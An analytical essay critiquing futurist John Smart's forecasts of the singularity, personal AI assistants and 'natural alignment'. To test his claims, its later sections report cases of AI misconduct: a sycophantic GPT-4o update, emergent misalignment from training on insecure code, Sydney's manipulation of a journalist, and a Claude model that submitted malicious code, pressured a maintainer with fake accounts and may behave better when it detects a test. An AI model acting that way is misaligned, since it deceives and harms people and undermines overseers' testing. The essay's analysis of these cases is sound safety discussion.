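Smart has seldom put a date on general AI, at least in the interviews that survive in writing. Danaylov lists "definition and timeline to general AI" among the topics of their March 2022 conversation but doesn't give Smart's answer. The summary of Faggella's 2026 interview on The Trajectory compares AGI to the emergence of cells or brains and gives no year. The only date available is about 2060, from the Stanford talk.

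According to the 2003 slides, people would recognise the event because an AI would "claim self-awareness". This turned out to be a poor criterion. In June 2022 a Google engineer published a conversation in which the company's chatbot LaMDA called itself a person, and few experts thought this showed anything more than its training on human writing.

The stages that lead up to 2060 are easier to check. Smart expected machines to have "significant though still limited autonomy" during the 2040s and strong autonomy from 2050. Models that can complete a day's software work unaided surely have some limited autonomy, and they arrived well over a decade early. His timetable has therefore already proved too slow on autonomy, the most important part of it.

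That doesn't make 2060 wrong for the singularity itself. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) when AI would beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming it happens this century. METR's trend suggests a much earlier date. If it continued, models would manage a year of skilled work, about 2,000 hours, after six more doublings, before the end of 2028. But a model that completes half of such software tasks could still fall well short of replacing every kind of professional. Smart's date is later than either source suggests, but not absurdly late.

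The date is much stronger than the reasoning behind it. Smart makes each period ten years shorter than the last, and this step largely determines where the series ends, but it doesn't come from the historical record. Changing the step slightly, while keeping the first period at 1390 to 1500, gives these results.

| Each period shorter by | First eight periods end in | Series runs out in |
|---|---|---|
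| 9 years | 1500, 1601, 1693, 1776, 1850, 1915, 1971, 2018 | 2118 |
| 10 years (Smart) | 1500, 1600, 1690, 1770, 1840, 1900, 1950, 1990 | 2050 |
| 11 years | 1500, 1599, 1687, 1764, 1830, 1885, 1929, 1962 | 1995 |

Changing the step by one year moves the end by decades, and we can't tell from the milestones which step is right. With steps of 11 years, one boundary falls exactly on 1687, when Newton published the *Principia*. With steps of nine, boundaries fall on 1776, when Watt's steam engines went into commercial use, and on 1971, when Intel sold the first microprocessor. Anyone who picks the landmarks afterwards can make all three series look convincing. Even Smart's coarser table, as Chou copied it, gives the length of the scientific age as 380 years but dates it from 1500 to 1770, which is 270 years. To last 380 years and end in 1770, the age would have to begin in 1390.

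People also remember more of the recent past. A historian listing turning points in 1700 would have found many in the seventeenth century and few in the ninth, and could have concluded that history was speeding up towards 1700. To avoid the charge of picking his own milestones, the futurist Ray Kurzweil plotted 15 lists drawn up by different people and institutions, and the gaps between events still shrank towards the present. Using many lists addresses one person's bias but not the list-makers' shared bias towards recent events, because they were all looking back from about the same date.

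## Personal AIs and the claim that AI will grow ethical

Smart expects most people to encounter advanced AI as a personal assistant, whenever it arrives. This assistant would hold a private model of one person's values and goals, learn from that person and act for them. He also expects AI in general to become more ethical as it becomes more capable, for the same reasons that living things cooperate.

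### From personality capture to personal AI

In 2003 Smart called the idea "personality capture". According to Chou's notes, cameras and spoken interfaces would learn enough about their users between 2020 and 2040 to make rough copies of them. During the 2040s the copies would come to model people's motives and emotions, and after 2060 whole personalities would start to move into machines. The copy was mainly a step towards uploading, and the notes mention few uses for it before then.

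By 2006 Smart was calling the copy a "digital twin". In Elon University's transcript, he says he wants it to handle his scheduling and screen strangers before he meets them, and he asks for as much privacy and control in the digital world as he has in the physical one. In *Your Digital Twin*, a proposal for a 2015 conference, Smart writes that twins would advise people on how to vote as well as what to read and buy, and that governments might need new laws to prevent "mobocracy", or rule by the crowd.

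On The Futurists in 2022, Smart presented the personal AI as a defence against marketers. Companies record what people click on, predict what each person will respond to and choose advertisements accordingly. People see only the resulting advertisements and cannot permanently refuse a whole type. A personal AI would sit between these companies and its owner, who would train it by swiping and talking. It would then recommend what to buy, watch and read, and whom to meet.

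An advertiser's model might learn that a man who is trying to stop gambling clicks on betting offers late at night, and so show him more of them. His personal AI might also predict that he would click, but hide the offers because he wants to stop. Smart wrote in his 2025 essay for Elon University that the personal AI will have arrived when people can permanently ban an advertisement for gambling or a drug just by asking.

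Smart told Fisher that these assistants would together be more powerful than the AIs of large corporations and would revitalise democracy. In his 2026 essay, he explains how this could happen by citing the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's research on nonviolent movements, in which governments gave way once 3.5% of the population took part. He suggests that the same share of people could direct their AIs to boycott a corrupt company or "flood a regulator with valid legal arguments".

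But Chenoweth counted people who turned out in person, often at some risk. Instructing software involves almost no effort or risk, so a government can learn much less from it about how far people will go. Regulators have also received fake comments in bulk before. In 2017 the US communications regulator received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, and one college student who opposed the repeal had produced 7.7 million.

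Smart warned on The Futurists that people could use personal AIs to retreat further into filter bubbles, where they meet only views like their own. He said the best managers and politicians will still "skate to the center" because they need to work with people who think differently. That may be true of the best politicians, but it gives little reason to think everyone else will do the same. Smart also worries about misuse, and recalled that a contributor to his project on the future of Facebook had foreseen how people might turn the site into a weapon if nobody moderated it.

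Smart told Fisher that autocracies would allow only far more restricted assistants, and that open networks would therefore outperform them. But an autocracy might instead hand out excellent assistants that send their users' data to the police, since a model of what each citizen wants and will do next would be the best surveillance tool any government has had.

### Who holds the model

All of this depends on the user controlling the model. Smart said it would sit on an encrypted cloud, just as people's texts and email do. A provider can store an encrypted message without being able to read it, but an AI has to work with its data, so some machine must decrypt it. That machine can be the user's own phone, or a server built so that even its operator cannot see the data. Apple has offered a service of the second kind since 2024, so private assistants are technically possible, but it is unclear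 whether companies will want to provide them.

IEEE's *Personal Digital Twins* (2022) reported that third parties were putting a lot of work into building digital twins of people, while few tools let people build and own twins of themselves. The personal data needed to build a twin is also scattered, and Imagining the Digital Future Center's *AI Is the World's Largest Magic 8 Ball* lists finances, correspondence, photographs and travels among the data that people do not fully control.

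Such data can be put up for sale when the company holding it fails, as happened with Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented companions. Users had shaped their companions by talking to them, much as Smart wants people to train a personal AI. The company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. State attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). The company's notice, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), reports that a buyer won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. User data will move with the service, except for data from people under 18.

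In the 2025 essay, Smart wrote that "the economics of making personal AIs don't work" while AIs cannot yet act for people and people do not trust them. One of his examples was Pi, an assistant designed to be kind, whose maker, Inflection, lost its leaders to Microsoft. He expected personal AIs to remain weak and little used for at least a decade.

A year later he was much more hopeful. He cited estimates, which he attributed to the research group Epoch AI, that computing by small, local AIs was growing 20-fold a year, against fivefold for large central ones, and that local AI would be more capable than central AI by 2031. Growth of 20-fold a year for five years would multiply local computing by 3.2 million, which is hard to believe because computing needs chips and electricity. Smart also expects personal AIs to run soon in private clouds "provided by major AI providers". He advises readers,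 "Don't just rent AI", but most people with such an assistant would still be renting it from a company that could change its terms or go bankrupt.

Demand may not push companies towards privacy either. Jurčys, a specialist on AI twins, told Lithuania's public broadcaster LRT (2026) that people in Silicon Valley want such twins for personal health and productivity at work. An assistant can help with both even if its maker keeps the user's data.

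### The adaptation curve

Smart takes these problems calmly because he expects new technologies to start badly. On his adaptation curve, the first generation of a technology usually dehumanises people, and a later one may make their lives more human. His examples include early cities and factories, and video games that players spent their time on in basements. In 2006 he said the second generation did about as much good as harm. By 2022 he thought the second generation was still dehumanising and the third would help only "with luck and good design".

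Cities fit the curve well. Many were deadly before they had sewers and clean water, but their residents now often live longer than people in the countryside. Slot machines went the other way, as manufacturers replaced levers with buttons and mechanical reels with screens, which let people play faster and lose more. Both technologies improved, but city governments had to answer to residents, while slot machine makers sold to casinos. Whether later assistants help their users will also depend on whom their makers have to please.

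The curve also has no dates. In 2022 Smart said that people were at the bottom of an "adaptive valley", where marketers had the most power to manipulate them. In 2025 he wrote that people were "still walking into" it and that the next ten years would bring more bad than good.

### The case for natural alignment

A private personal AI could still be dangerous if it had bad aims. Smart's answer is natural alignment, the thesis that AI will become safe by taking on the mechanisms that keep living systems cooperative. According to Danaylov's notes from September 2022, Smart was writing a newsletter series on this thesis with Nakul Gupta.

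1. AI has advanced by copying how brains work, which Smart calls neuromimicry.
2. To advance much further, designers will have to copy how genes and development build organisms, which he calls biomimicry.
3. In living networks, empathy and ethics keep the whole adaptive.
4. Capable AIs will therefore acquire empathy and ethics.

Reletter's *A biomicry approach to designing safer, more ethical, and loyal AI systems* reproduces the opening lines of several essays. The essays begin with emotionally healthy AIs, which would use their feelings and their models of other minds to develop empathy and then a shared ethics. "Immunity" would protect the group, which in the 2026 essay means that AIs check one another for deception and neutralise those that do harm. Smart thinks emotion is necessary because it settles questions that logic cannot resolve.

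### Copying brains and copying genes

Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of nerve cells. Smart told The Futurists that Google DeepMind's Go-playing programs also copied the way dopamine distributes reward in the brain, which simplifies the history. In the 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out the best-known rule for learning from mistaken predictions of reward, partly from psychologists' studies of animals. Neuroscientists noticed only in the 1990s that dopamine cells seemed to follow the same rule.

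Smart could welcome this correction, since brains and machines reaching the same solution is the kind of convergence he calls development. But the shared solution is a way of predicting rewards. Smart compares the "value network" in these programs to a gut feeling, but it only estimates who will win from a given position. An AI can copy that part of a brain without gaining any concern for its opponent. Much of today's AI is also unlike a brain. Erden (2025) describes the dominant method as slow, incremental statistical optimisation of large, unstructured networks.

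Biomimicry would change how the network forms. The human genome holds roughly 750 megabytes of information, far too little to list the brain's 100 trillion or so connections, so genes set rules for growth instead. In comments on his 2021 essay, Smart explained that a few types of cell form a predictable framework, and the other cells wire themselves up inside it partly by chance. A developmental AI would likewise grow its network from a compact code. Designers would vary the code, keep the versions that grew best and repeat the process. Smart hopes to reproduce the social instincts that humans evolved along with their intelligence.

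His own essays are good evidence that AI can advance without any of this. In 2026 he wrote that AI had crossed the threshold of "recursive self-improvement", because OpenAI had said that a version of GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug its own training. Nobody had yet made the discoveries in neuroscience and genetics that he had called necessary a year earlier. If designers can make AI more capable without copying biological development, social instincts will not come as a by-product.

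Designers could still copy nature for safety, but Baldi and Segerie, in *The Parallels Between Natural and Artificial Intelligence Safety*, point out that human history shows natural intelligence to be unsafe, and that both nature and people have added layers of protection against it. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, also argues that people need to revise what they expect of safety in general AI.

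Human-like emotion can also make a machine harder to trust. The Transmitter describes Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that told a journalist in 2023 that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Sydney had learned from human writing, which contains jealousy as well as kindness.

### Networks that win while their members die

Smart's evidence that networks become kinder comes mainly from human history. He cites Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* and Norbert Elias's *The Civilizing Process*, which argue that people have become less violent and more self-controlled over the centuries. He admits that the reasons are "yet-unclear" but proposes one, a "network ethics and empathy" that grows as a civilisation becomes more complex.

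People mostly cooperate with those who can help or harm them in return. How people treat other species may be a better guide to how a far more capable AI would treat humans, and it is less encouraging. Complex modern societies have produced animal-welfare laws and vegetarian movements, but they also slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, many more than any earlier society did.

Smart's maxim that networks always win does not guarantee that their members survive. Even if he is right that life's genetic complexity survived every mass extinction, the non-bird dinosaurs still died, and the survival of genes they shared with mammals did not help them. AI could preserve human knowledge and continue the growth of complexity while people fared as badly as those dinosaurs, and by Smart's measure the network would have won.

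He did respond to a similar objection about Rome. Alex, a reader of the essay, pointed out that western Europe took more than a thousand years to recover from the empire's fall. Smart replied that the network had kept progressing elsewhere and on a smaller scale. Scientific knowledge moved to the Middle East, Benedictine monks spread practical skills, and water wheels multiplied. Alex answered that life in England had become worse for many people after the Romans left. Both can be right, because knowledge can grow while many people's lives get worse.

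Danaylov's *Foresight is Your Hidden Superpower* (2022) lists "whether we live in a child-proof universe" among that year's interview topics, next to existential threats. The phrase suggests a universe in which a young civilisation cannot easily destroy itself, as a toddler cannot easily get hurt in a child-proofed house. The notes do not include Smart's answer. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence for the idea, because only a civilisation that has survived can ask the question. Even if life as a whole were safe in such a universe, a single species might not be.

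### What training selects for

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent machine might have making paperclips as its only goal. Alex raised a version of this worry, asking whether robots might simply extend the "paperclip maximizers" of today's corporations. Smart's direct reply dealt with how fast machines learn and did not address what goals they would have.

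Smart could reasonably answer that Bostrom's thesis concerns which minds are possible, while he is predicting which ones people will build and keep. His 2026 essay says that "we are domesticating our machines", since developers repair or retire AIs that do not work well with people, and rogue AIs are useless to the network. The dispute is then about how AIs are selected rather than how intelligent they are. *Making alignment a law of the universe* explains why selection matters so much. An AI that gets gravity wrong has a reason to correct itself, because knowing about gravity helps with any goal. Sharing human values does not help with every goal, so an AI without them has no reason to adopt them unless people design its environment to supply one.

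Developers do supply reasons, though not always the ones they intended. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model using, among other signals, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. Users' approval had selected for flattery, as one would expect if training produces the behavior it rewards. The quick withdrawal supports Smart, but OpenAI acted quickly because the fault was obvious.

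In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the assistant did not mention to the user. The resulting model gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class. A model's values therefore seem to be connected, and bad conduct in one area can spread to others.

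Smart could take some encouragement from this, because good conduct might spread in the same way. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a few hundred good examples were enough to reverse the misalignment. In both studies, however, the training data determined whether models' conduct improved or worsened. *A Plan B for AI safety* (2026) similarly found that training on examples of biomimicry strengthened models' preference for solutions inspired by biology. These results don't suggest that capable models become more empathetic on their own.

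A test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 bears more directly on empathy. According to the institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access and was running without its cyber safeguards, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted. Anthropic's own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In the institute's replays of the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Smart expects an AI's ability to model other minds to lead to empathy, but this AI could recognise harm to another person and attack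 anyway.

The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less, as Smart would predict if developers correct the worst behaviour. Statements that they were being tested also appeared more often in these models' output. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising a test, and selection cannot remove a fault that appears only when nobody is testing. People who domesticated wolves did not have this problem, because a wolf could not tell when its keeper was testing its tameness.

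*The Selfish Machine* supports Smart's comparison with domestication up to a point. It argues that selfishness comes from blind natural selection and that breeders can select for docility instead, so even a competitive market need not produce power-hungry AI. The danger comes if AIs "go feral" and reproduce and compete without human supervision. Smart wants people to keep selecting their machines, but he also believes that healthy systems are about 95% "out of control" and predicts that AI will be too. Domestication offers less protection the more literally he means that.

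### AI as a successor

Smart told Fisher in 2024 that he dislikes the word "post-human" because he thinks AIs will become human and people will become more human. He said the digital version of a person would keep learning like a child, feel to its owner like part of them, and remain for their children after they died. In 2003 he had sounded more as if he expected AI to take over from humans. Chou recorded him saying "We're about to hand over the baton". Smart didn't say to whom, but later in the talk he predicted a self-aware AI in about 2060.

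The change is partly in vocabulary. If AIs count as human, then humans are never succeeded, whatever happens to people with bodies. In 2021 Smart wrote that he did not see "how biology remains influential for much longer, from a cosmic perspective". In his 2026 essay, he expects AIs to gain rights and hopes that most of those that do will remain under the control of individual people. He has not explained why a being with rights and superior intelligence would accept this control.

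The 2026 interview with Faggella is part of Worthy Successor, a series about which intelligences deserve to steer the future after humanity. In *Evolution from Cells to Super-intelligence*, Faggella summarises Smart's view of AGI as a "meta-system transition" comparable in size to the emergence of cells or brains. Smart's essay from the same year adds the reassurance that when a new kind of network appears, the older ones "don't disappear" but reorganise their relations with it.

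Biology supports Smart's claim, but few people would accept the terms on which simpler life has survived. Bacteria still thrive billions of years after more complex cells appeared. Some of their relatives became mitochondria, which supply those cells with energy. Mitochondria have lost nearly all their genes and can no longer live alone. Cells also survived the arrival of animals, but a human body now kills tens of billions of its own cells every day for the good of the whole.
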